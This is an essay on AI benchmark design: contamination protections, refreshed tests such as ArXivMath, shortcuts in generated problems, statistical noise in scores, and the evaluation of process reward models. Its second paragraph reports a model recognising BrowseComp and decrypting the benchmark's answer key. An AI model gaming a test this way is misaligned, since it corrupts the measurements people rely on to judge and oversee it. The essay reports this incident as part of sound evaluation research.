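Benchmark developers who want to publish their questions have two simple protections. One is a marker string, a long random sequence of characters placed in every test file. Model developers can search their training data for the string and discard the files that contain it. A model that can complete the string was probably trained on one of those files. This protection depends on model developers choosing to filter, and the filter misses copies of a problem that leave out the string, such as one in a forum post.

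The other method is encryption, which keeps readable questions or answers out of text collected from the web. But researchers need the key, so it is often public too. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that a model recognised BrowseComp, a test of web research, and decrypted its answers. The Decoder reports that the key was in public code. This kind of encryption may still prevent accidental training on the test, but it no longer stops a capable agent with web access from reading the answers.

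### Problems newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a problem that nobody had written when its training ended. LiveCodeBench records the release date of each programming contest problem, so that testers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. MathArena ran models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems came out.

Competitions have since become too easy for the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how the MathArena team retired all of its competition tests and now takes problems from new research papers. For the team's ArXivMath benchmark, a language model reads the abstracts of recent papers and rejects about 95% of them. It then reads the remaining papers in full and extracts a question with a single answer. Another pass checks that the paper supports the answer and that the question doesn't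 give it away, and then a person reviews the result. Each monthly edition takes about $100 in model use and a day of human work, and the team retires it after three months. Even so, the team skipped July 2026 because it couldn't afford to create the edition and run the models on it.

Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always score about the same on editions from before and after their release, which suggests that leaks have had little effect so far. But the answer to a recent question may follow from an older result, so in August 2026 they began to favour papers that settle an open question. Such papers supplied 25 of that month's 57 questions. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, still answered 96.5% of the August questions correctly.

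Models score further below the maximum on MathArena's other benchmarks, but one of these also had to change within months. BrokenArXiv, which asks models to prove false statements, was MathArena's hardest test when it appeared in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since saturated that version. ArXivLean, which requires proofs that a computer can check, is now the hardest, with a best score of 47.2%.

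### Changing the numbers in known problems

Writing new problems takes effort, so some developers make variants of old ones. GSM-Symbolic does this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by turning them into templates. The egg problem would become:

*[Name] fills b boxes with e eggs each, drops d eggs and sells the rest for p dollars apiece. How much does [name] earn?*

The name and the four numbers vary, and the program recomputes the answer as

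(b × e − d) × p

The original has b = 4, e = 6, d = 5 and p = 2, which gives 38. With 7 boxes of 8 eggs, 9 dropped and a price of 3 dollars, the answer is (56 − 9) × 3 = 141. The template also needs conditions, such as d < b × e, so that the farmer can't drop more eggs than she has.

Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of original problems but only 85% of variants with different numbers. It may have memorised some of the originals, or the new numbers may have made the problems harder. For example, 47 × 3 is harder than 19 × 2, and random numbers can produce strange questions, such as one about eggs at 90 dollars each. To separate these causes, a tester can keep the new numbers in the same range as the old ones and generate many sets of variants. If the model scores between 82% and 88% on each of fifty such sets, its 95% on the originals is hard to explain without memorisation.

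If the score doesn't drop, the model probably didn't rely on memorised answers. But new numbers don't rule out the task contamination that Nwadike and colleagues describe, because the type of problem stays the same.

For code, DyCodeEval has language models rewrite the story around a programming problem while keeping the algorithm the same. This changes more than the names and numbers, but the rewrite can introduce mistakes, so somebody has to check that the new problem still matches its tests.

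### Generated problems can contain shortcuts

A program can also generate complete problems, as RandomCalculation does with arithmetic. Each new problem then takes almost no effort to produce, and the exact question is guaranteed to be new. But the generated problems may follow patterns, and a model can learn those instead of the skill being tested.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found this in CLadder, a generator from 2023 that produces yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Researchers have used it in more than 20 evaluations. A typical question describes which things influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks whether an action would make an outcome more likely.

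Many of these questions follow the same template. A medical version might state that 40% of untreated patients and 60% of treated patients recover, then ask whether treatment increases the chance of recovery. A proper answer may require correcting for other influences. For instance, if doctors mainly treat the healthier patients, the treatment could be useless or harmful despite these numbers. But in CLadder's data, comparing the two percentages and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer. Another type of question has an even simpler shortcut. The answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one thing affects another, and always "yes" if it asks whether one thing does *not* affect another.

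To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as question length, the order of the probabilities and whether certain words appeared. The classifier reached 87% accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84% when it answered directly and 94% when it could reason first. Four open language models scored between 52% and 64% at first, and all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 examples from CLadder's public data.

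They then removed information that a causal analysis needs. Deleting the background conditions, the causal structure or both lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When some or all of the probabilities were deleted, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

These results show that a high CLadder score isn't evidence of causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues also consider learned shortcuts the most likely explanation for the models' scores, but that is less certain. Some altered questions have a fixed answer that doesn't depend on the probabilities, so guessing isn't the right baseline for them. And on one type of question about what would have happened otherwise, the random forest got 49% right while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94%, so at least the surface features Clarke and colleagues tested can't explain GPT-5.5's score.

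Their last test is also hard to interpret. All the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another team, and Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the skill doesn't transfer. But the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% there, so CounterBench's answers must also be partly predictable from surface features. It is surprising, too, that strong reasoning models did no better than guessing. This could be due to a fault in the questions or in the prompt, which asked for a one-word answer.

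Clarke and colleagues suggest three remedies. Developers could build a generator whose only patterns are real features of the subject, though Clarke and colleagues think this is unlikely to succeed. Developers could also keep the generator and all its output private, or always compare language models with a simple model trained on the public data. The simple model is the easiest remedy to adopt, and it would suit reward models well. For example, if a template always made wrong solutions to the egg problem by subtracting one egg too many, a small classifier trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions could find that pattern before anyone trusted the benchmark.

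### Why reward models also need new answers

Keeping a reward model's test new takes new answers as well as new problems, because the reward model has to score whatever the current policy produces. Answers from an old policy contain that policy's mistakes, and policies make different mistakes as they improve.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models, which answered more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic and then judged samples of one another's answers without seeing the reference. When stronger models wrote the answers, the verifiers accepted slightly more of the correct ones but rejected far fewer of the wrong ones. Filtering out the answers that GPT-4o rejected closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter one, because the smaller model's errors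 were easier to catch. A benchmark built from weak models' answers will therefore overstate how well a reward model catches a strong model's errors.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. Three leading models of 2025 solved 80 recent olympiad problems, and experts labelled every step of 200 solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scores an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored only 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions. Weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. The newer answers explain only part of this drop, because the problems are also harder. Most require proofs instead of a final answer, and the annotators also marked a step wrong if its justification was insufficient. Measuring the effect of newer answers alone would require old and new policies to solve the same problems, with the same labelling rules applied to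 both.

A verifier's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those odds, a verifier that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept roughly 37% to 68% of its own. A benchmark whose answers all come from one model could therefore put verifiers based on that model at a disadvantage.

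Answers become outdated even within a single training run. Pan and colleagues note that the policy moves steadily further from the answers the reward model was trained on. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore keep updating one of their reward models while the policy trains (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 2026). A fixed benchmark can't show whether a reward model keeps up with such changes.

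### What a refreshed reward-model benchmark would need

Each edition would need recent problems, with several answers to each problem from current policies in different model families. Right and wrong answers to a problem should come from the same policy, as in RM-Bench's mathematics and code items. Wrong answers may be hard to find, because GPT-6.1 Sol, at 96.5% accuracy, makes only about two mistakes on a set of 57 questions. Developers would have to find harder problems rather than add answers from weaker models, whose errors are easier to detect.

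The cost depends mostly on the labels. If checking against a reference answer is enough, a program or language model can label the answers, and MathArena's low cost suggests that a monthly edition would be affordable. But to label individual steps, Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions, or more than two and a half hours each. The models that wrote those solutions are already well behind the best of late 2026.

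Test items for reward models would be easier to keep private than FrontierMath's problems. Many reward models have public weights, so the benchmark's developers could run them on their own computers and publish each edition's items only when they retire it.

No regularly refreshed benchmark of this kind seems to exist as of early December 2026. Malik and colleagues used previously unreleased prompts for RewardBench 2, but the set has stayed fixed since. Recent work still relies on fixed sets. *JudgePanel* (August 2026) evaluates its judge on JudgeBench, RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates a reward model on fresh answers from the policy being trained, then evaluates it on six established benchmarks.

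The closest substitute comes from Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena. It trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to compare the answers of later models with answers from its live website. The later models' overall scores correlated highly with their scores from human votes. This tests a reward model on new answers, but it measures human preference, not correctness. A model's overall score can also be accurate when many individual comparisons are wrong, because the errors partly cancel out, whereas in training the policy learns from the individual scores.

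### Comparing one edition with the next

Each refresh makes progress harder to track. Epoch AI keeps the 350 original problems as a separate benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, because scores from before and after the corrections aren't directly comparable. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test that updates its prompts automatically, reports that the new prompts were 0.06 points harder on average, on a scale where models scored from 0.17 to 0.89. A model tested only on the new version would look less safe than an equally safe model tested only on the old one.

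Nor can developers simply add a fixed number of points for a harder edition, as the ArXivMath scores reported by Dekoninck and colleagues show:

| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |

From September to October, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell by about 1 point and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell by 18.5. Each edition has only about 50 questions, so chance may explain part of the difference.

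Replacing a test's questions gradually makes consecutive versions easier to compare, because most of the questions stay the same. LiveBench, a general test of language models, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position* (2026). But some questions remain in use for about six months, long enough to enter a new model's training data.

A statistical alternative is item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each problem together. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

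1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model with ability θ = 1 solves 73% of problems with difficulty b = 0 and 50% of those with b = 1. If an unchanged model scores 73% on one edition of a test and 50% on the next, the new edition must be harder by 1. Dekoninck and colleagues use a method of this type to estimate that o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, would score 17.6% on MathArena's current tests, compared with 80.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

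The calculation is wrong if the model had already seen the older edition. Part of the drop in its score then occurs because it can no longer rely on memorised answers, but the method treats the whole drop as added difficulty and so overrates models tested only on the new edition. Reward-model developers could reduce this risk by running a fixed group of older reward models, all released before either edition, on every new test set. This would take little compute, since a reward model only has to score stored answers.

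## How much of a reported gain is noise or set-up?

Even a test that no model has seen can make a method look better than it is. Many papers on reasoning report gains of a few points on tests with 30 to 500 problems, and chance alone can produce differences of that size. So can the test settings, such as the prompt or the number of attempts each model gets.

### How much chance contributes

AIME has 30 problems a year. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a test as a random sample of all the problems it could have contained. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

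SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

On a 30-problem test, the score of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of √(0.25 / 30) = 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is about 13 points for two such models. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, so one model would have to lead by more than 25 points, or at least eight problems. On MATH-500, a lead of 5 points is enough when both models score near 80%.

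Part of this error comes from the policy, which samples its answers at random and may solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next. The rest comes from the choice of problems, since another 30 might have suited the model better. Repeated sampling reduces only the variation between runs. Let x be the model's chance of solving a given problem and σ² the variance of a single attempt at it. If researchers average K attempts per problem, the variance of the score is

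(Var(x) + average σ² / K) / n

In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. On 30 problems, the standard error then falls from 9.1 points with one attempt per problem to 5.8 with ten and 5.4 with 64. More attempts can't bring it below 5.3.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, also reduces variation between runs, but Miller advises against using it for this purpose. If the problems in the example were true-or-false questions and the model always gave its likelier answer, it would solve every problem with x above 0.5 and no others. Every run would give the same score, but Var(x) would triple to 1/4 and the standard error would return to 9.1 points.

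A better remedy is to compare two models problem by problem. Problems that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so some of the error from the choice of problems cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models near 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the 5% criterion if their scores are neither paired in this way nor averaged over several answers per problem. Either method alone lowers the threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang finds that, for pairs of models, variation between runs is usually larger than the error from the choice of problems, so averaging helps a great deal once the comparison is paired. With only one answer per problem, the paired difference has about the same standard error as a single model's score, which on AIME is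 9 points, compared with 13 for an unpaired difference.

These formulas assume that the problems are independent. Miller gives MGSM as an example of a test where they aren't, because it has the same 250 grade-school problems in ten languages. Treating its 2,500 questions as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 points, while treating the translations of each problem as a group gives 1.62. RewardBench's 984 code pairs probably repeat the same 164 problems in six programming languages. If a reward model with 95% accuracy got either all six versions of a problem right or all six wrong, its standard error would be 1.7 points instead of 0.7. Leads at the top of that ranking were as small as 0.3 points.

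Rankings also involve many comparisons. Six models form 15 pairs, and if each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%. Mandujano Reyes (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026) therefore argues that rankings need a correction for the number of comparisons as well as pairing of results by question.

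### Running the same model again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this variation by running nine reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on 20 random seeds each (the numbers that start the random sampling). They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15 points is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points. In their later results, most standard deviations on AIME are between 3 and 7 points.

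They also varied the settings:

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster, five in all | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | 0 points for one model, 4.5 for another |
| Chat template left out | Lower for models trained to follow instructions |
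| Shorter limit on answers | Lower, because the limit cuts off unfinished solutions |

Chance accounts for part of these figures. If a model's runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points and each of eleven temperatures is tested with ten runs, the highest and lowest averages will typically differ by about 5 points even if temperature has no effect. The 4.5-point software difference comes from only three runs per program, so it could also be due to chance.

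*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* offers an explanation for the differences between clusters that ran the same model with the same settings. The type and number of graphics processors, and how many questions they process at once, slightly change how numbers are rounded. A rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of a long solution, even when the model always picks the most probable token. Fixing the seed and temperature therefore doesn't guarantee the same score on another machine.

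### Which gains survived a standard test

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models on the same software and hardware, tuning the sampling settings for each model. They ran AIME ten times and MATH-500 three times. The trained models below all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on a stronger model's solutions. Their developers then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The number after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

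| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

They conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. The large gains that the Open-RS developers had reported disappeared in the new test. Light-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.3% for its starting model.

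STILL-3 is probably better on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its lead there, averaged over ten runs, is 6.0 points, which is 2.6 times the standard error that run-to-run variation would cause. The verdict on STILL-3 is too harsh if it rests on the spread between single runs, because an average of ten runs is much more stable than one run. But the lead shrinks to 1.7 points on the 2025 problems, so there is little evidence that the improvement extends to other problems.

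Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a model with less earlier training. Three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, but left its AIME 2025 score within about 2 points of where it started. Gains from supervised training on a stronger model's solutions also held up well. OpenThinker-7B, for example, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for the model it started from.

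### Weak baselines and unequal budgets

A reported gain also depends on how well researchers measured the starting model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and reached 78.5% after training with an answer checker. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same starting model at 64.3%, which would make the gain 14 points instead of 29. This assumes the trained model would still score 78.5% in their set-up, which only a new test of both models could show.

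In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards effective, but argue that many papers overstate what it adds. One reason is that papers often report pass@k for the trained policy but give the baseline far fewer attempts, which inflates the gain because pass@k rises with the number of attempts.

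To show how much the set-up matters, Tu and colleagues retested seven trained models with 32 attempts per problem, averaged the results, and compared them with 14 published scores. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3 fell from 46.7% to 30.9% and STILL-3 from 39.3% to 31.5%, but six of the 14 scores rose. They note that some of the published scores used a different metric. Because the comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, it shows that scores depend on the set-up but not how much each gain shrinks.

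Hochlehnert and colleagues provide better evidence on equal budgets because they gave DeepScaleR and its starting model the same number of attempts. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led by 9.0 points with one attempt, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. On AIME 2025, the corresponding leads were 4.4, 3.6 and 2.2 points. This fits the view that training mostly made the policy more likely to find solutions it could already reach, which still helps a user who wants one answer.

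Tu and colleagues also warn that accuracy can rise because a model leaves fewer questions unanswered. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered in a factual test, while a model from the same family trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions that both attempted, the model trained with reinforcement learning was less accurate, at 10.0% compared with 12.5%. Reinforcement learning may not have caused the drop in unanswered questions, because a related model with only supervised training left 102.

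Best-of-N results for reward models have a similar budget problem. *VisualPRM* (2025) describes a PRM for problems with images. Using it to choose among eight answers from InternVL2.5-8B, a model that reads images and text, raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 32.8% to 41.2%, but the baseline was a single answer. Majority voting over eight answers, which uses no reward model, came within 2.4 points of the PRM and so achieved about 6 of the 8.4 points of improvement.

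Comparisons of model verifiers can also allow some models more judgements than others. On ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight judgements from each open language model, but used only one judgement each from GPT-4o and o1-mini. They describe the open model QwQ-32B-Preview, which had an F1 of 71.5, as competitive with GPT-4o, which scored 61.9. Some of that lead may come from the seven extra judgements.

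### From step scores to a verdict

A PRM's best-of-N result also depends on the rule for combining its step scores. In the *VisualPRM* experiments, the same PRM reached 41.1% with the average step score, 40.4% with the lowest and 35.9% with the highest. The choice of rule alone changed the result by more than 5 points. The best rule depends partly on how the PRM was trained, which the next section covers.

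A more complex selection rule has more settings to tune, which can inflate its reported gain. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained BetaPRM, which estimates how reliable each of its step scores is. Their selection rule subtracts a penalty for unreliable steps from the average score. They chose its two settings from 15 combinations and don't mention using separate data to do so, while the ordinary PRM in the comparison had nothing to tune. BetaPRM scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other, with average gains of 1.3 to 3.4 points. This consistency is encouraging, but some of it comes from tuning if Li and colleagues chose the settings on the test problems. The mildest penalties stay close to the plain average, so the best of the 15 combinations will rarely do worse than the ordinary rule. The test sets are also small. The OlympiadBench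 percentages for reward-model selection are all consistent with a set of 150 problems, in which a 4-point gain is six problems.

For judgements of individual steps, the threshold matters in the same way. Suppose a PRM scores the steps of a correct solution 0.98, 0.75 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5 it accepts every step, but with 0.8 it rejects the second. Researchers have used several rules for VisualProcessBench, a set of 2,866 solutions to problems with images in which people labelled every step:

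- *VisualPRM*, which introduced the benchmark, mentions a threshold but gives no value in its description of the test.
- *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) counts a step as correct if the PRM gives "+" a higher probability than "−", which amounts to a threshold of 0.5.
- *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses 0.8 for every PRM.
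- Li and colleagues try many thresholds for each PRM and keep the one with the highest "overall validation F1", without naming a separate validation set.

If Li and colleagues tuned the threshold on the benchmark itself, chance probably inflated the scores very little, because one number can't overfit about 24,000 steps. But the scores would then show how well a PRM separates right from wrong steps at its best threshold, which a user without labelled steps doesn't know. A fixed threshold of 0.8 may suit one PRM but be too strict for another. At that threshold, the best PRM in the 2026 comparison led BetaPRM by only 1.4 points, so different thresholds might change the order. *MPBench* (2025), a similar benchmark, also sets its threshold in advance.

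Of the six PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested on ProcessBench, only two, both from Skywork, had a threshold tuned on its grade-school problems. The tuning may have lowered their scores on the harder parts. Correct olympiad solutions have about nine steps, compared with five for grade-school problems. A PRM that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, accepts 77% of correct five-step solutions but only 63% of nine-step ones. The larger Skywork PRM's F1 fell from 70.8 on grade-school problems to 21.0 on the hardest part, but the threshold is unlikely to be the main cause, because the F1 of a PRM without a tuned threshold fell from 50.4 to 15.8.

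The prompt plays a similar role for model verifiers. If its wording makes a verifier too lenient about missing steps, testing more solutions only gives a more precise estimate of the same distorted score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors leave out the variation from prompt wording and the choice of judge. They were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, on safety and political ideology. The effect may be weaker when a verifier only compares a mathematical answer with a reference.

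### What others need to repeat a result

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the standard error of each score, and the paired difference between models. Tu and colleagues ask for equal numbers of attempts, a plot of accuracy against the number of attempts, and a test of model verifiers with several prompts. They require at least three seeds, while Hochlehnert and colleagues ask for ten on small tests. If the standard deviation between runs is 4.8 points, the standard error from sampling is 2.8 points with three runs and 1.5 with ten. *ReasonBENCH* provides software for repeated runs and reports how much both accuracy and cost vary.

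Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend publishing the code, prompts and model outputs, and tuning the sampling settings for each model. Tuning should use separate problems, because when many temperatures are tried on a 30-problem test, one can score best by luck. A paper on a reward model should also report the rule for combining step scores, the threshold and the data used to choose it, the exact input format, and the majority-voting score for the same number of answers. Publishing the result for every problem lets others run a paired test without repeating the experiment.

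Repeated tests can agree closely when the set-up is careful. On AIME 2024, Hochlehnert et al. and Tu et al. measured 29.7% and 30.9%, respectively, for Open-RS3, whose developers had reported 46.7%. They measured 37.0% and 38.5% for DeepScaleR, compared with a reported 43.1%, and 34.7% and 31.5% for STILL-3, compared with a reported 39.3%.

A repeat of the *VisualPRM* experiments had mixed results. *VRPRM* (2025) compares a new PRM with VisualPRM and reports almost the same score for VisualPRM on VisualProcessBench as the original paper, 62.2 against 62.0. The best-of-8 results for InternVL2.5-8B agree less well:

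| Benchmark | Original, without and with VisualPRM | Gain | Repeat, without and with VisualPRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 64.5%, 68.5% | 4.0 | 58.7%, 67.5% | 8.8 |
| MathVision | 17.0%, 25.7% | 8.7 | 19.0%, 24.4% | 5.5 |
| MathVerse | 22.8%, 35.8% | 13.0 | 26.7%, 33.9% | 7.2 |
| WeMath | 23.5%, 36.5% | 13.0 | 30.0%, 35.8% | 5.8 |
| LogicVista | 36.0%, 43.8% | 7.8 | 35.1%, 41.2% | 6.0 |
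| MMMU | 56.2%, 60.2% | 4.0 | 52.0%, 55.3% | 3.3 |

The two papers' scores differ by an average of 2.1 points with VisualPRM and 3.9 points without it, so much of the disagreement about the gains comes from the baseline. The original paper took some of its scores from a public leaderboard, which may have used different settings.

The new PRM's gain is harder to interpret. It raised the same policy's average by 21.8 points, compared with 6.1 for VisualPRM. Its training prompts include the reference answer, and the paper describes their format as aligned with the evaluation. If the prompts for best-of-8 selection also included the reference answer, the new PRM could have picked correct solutions by checking their final answers against it. VisualPRM could not have done this, because it gets only the image, the question and the steps.

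## Does a right answer show right reasoning?

On hard problems, a right answer is weak evidence of right reasoning, because language models often reach it through faulty steps. In the egg problem, a policy might write 24 − 5 = 18 and then 18 × 2 = 38, reaching the right answer through two wrong steps. Best-of-N tests usually mark the chosen solution by its final answer, so they would give this solution full credit. They are therefore a poor test of process reward models (PRMs), which are supposed to find wrong steps.

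### How often faulty steps lead to right answers

In the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues report a faulty step in many solutions with a right final answer: 32.2% of those from OlympiadBench and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. The grade-school part has only seven solutions with a right answer and a faulty step. All the solutions came from open models from 2024, and stronger models may do better.

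Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same pattern in a single policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They checked by hand a random sample of its solutions that reached the right answer, and faulty steps were more common on harder problems.

Sampling more answers doesn't solve the problem. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking of final answers with manual marking of solutions and found a gap between the two at every number of samples it tested.

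### Best-of-N can favour a lenient PRM

Suppose a policy generates two solutions to the egg problem. The first makes the two mistakes above but ends with the correct answer, 38. The second subtracts correctly but then writes 19 × 2 = 36. A strict PRM may score the second solution higher because it has only one mistake, and best-of-N counts that choice as wrong. A PRM that ignores the steps and favours a plausible final answer may select the first solution, which best-of-N counts as correct.

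Zhang and colleagues tested for this effect by training PRMs on step labels from different sources. They used each PRM to choose among eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to each question in seven tests, and also evaluated it on ProcessBench.

| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions by a language model (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
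| Completions by a language model (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, the best-of-8 ranking is the reverse of the ProcessBench ranking. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to bias in best-of-N, but the best-of-8 differences are small. The PRM trained on their own completion data leads the human-labelled one by 1.0 point, and about two thirds of that lead comes from 13 of the 272 problems in the Minerva Math test. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 barely separates the four PRMs. Their best-of-8 accuracies differ by at most 1.6 points, while their ProcessBench F1 scores differ by up to 27.6, and all four score below majority voting, which reaches 66.2%.

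Best-of-N also does not distinguish a PRM from an outcome reward model. Zhang and colleagues' strongest PRM scored 69.3% in the same test, and an outcome reward model of the same size scored 68.9%. On ProcessBench, where they gave the outcome reward model the solution one step at a time, the PRM scored 78.3 and the outcome reward model scored 38.9.

Zhang and colleagues tested leniency directly on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a faulty step. They report the share of errors each PRM identified, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, so the seven grade-school solutions together get as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. When every solution is weighted equally, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels found about 4% of the errors, the one trained on human labels 33%, and their two released PRMs 56% and 66%. With the same weighting, the score of Skywork-PRM-7B,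 an outside model, falls from the reported 27.8% to about 17%.

A PRM may have flagged the wrong step in some of the remaining solutions, so the low figures don't mean that it accepted all of them.

### Low scores on the last step

Zhang and colleagues also found that four PRMs from other groups gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score fell on a random step, it would be the last one in about 11% of nine-step solutions. The last step usually contains the final answer, so they conclude that optimising PRMs for best-of-N makes them more like outcome reward models.

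The cause of this pattern is less clear than the pattern itself. One of the four PRMs was trained on Math-Shepherd labels. A completion that continues from a wrong final answer almost never reaches the right one, so the last step often gets the lowest label. Two others derive their step scores from labels on complete solutions. The training labels could therefore explain much of the pattern even if nobody had tuned these PRMs for best-of-N.

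### Last, lowest or product

The meaning of the step scores also determines how to combine them. Suppose a PRM scores three four-step solutions as follows:

| Solution | Step scores | Last | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.32 |
| B | 0.98, 0.98, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 | **0.49** |
| C | 0.90, 0.40, 0.80, 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.40 | 0.27 |

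Each rule ranks a different solution first. If a score is the probability that the step is correct, as with labels from humans or a judge, the product is a natural choice because it gives the probability that the whole solution is correct, provided the steps are independent. Using the lowest score is more cautious, since the solution is rated by its weakest step. C loses under both rules because its second step is probably wrong.

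If the PRM was trained on completions, each step's score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. In that case, C looked doubtful after its second step but promising by the end. The last score already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying all four scores would count the same doubts more than once.

Zhang and colleagues report that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on completions, while the product and the lowest score suited the other two kinds. In their supplementary results, however, the last score was never the best rule for three outside PRMs trained by the Math-Shepherd method. One of them, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, reached 63.1% with the last score and 64.9% with the product. The theory is a sensible starting point, but developers should still choose the rule by testing on separate problems. Zhang and colleagues also concede that using only the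 last score departs from the original purpose of a PRM.

### Tests with planted errors

Their main remedy is to add a step-level test such as ProcessBench to best-of-N. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed test by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a specified kind of error. The eight kinds of error include a redundant step, circular reasoning, a contradiction between steps, a theorem used where it doesn't hold, and a missing condition. A ninth group of 165 items has no errors and tests whether a PRM accepts different correct solutions to the same problem.

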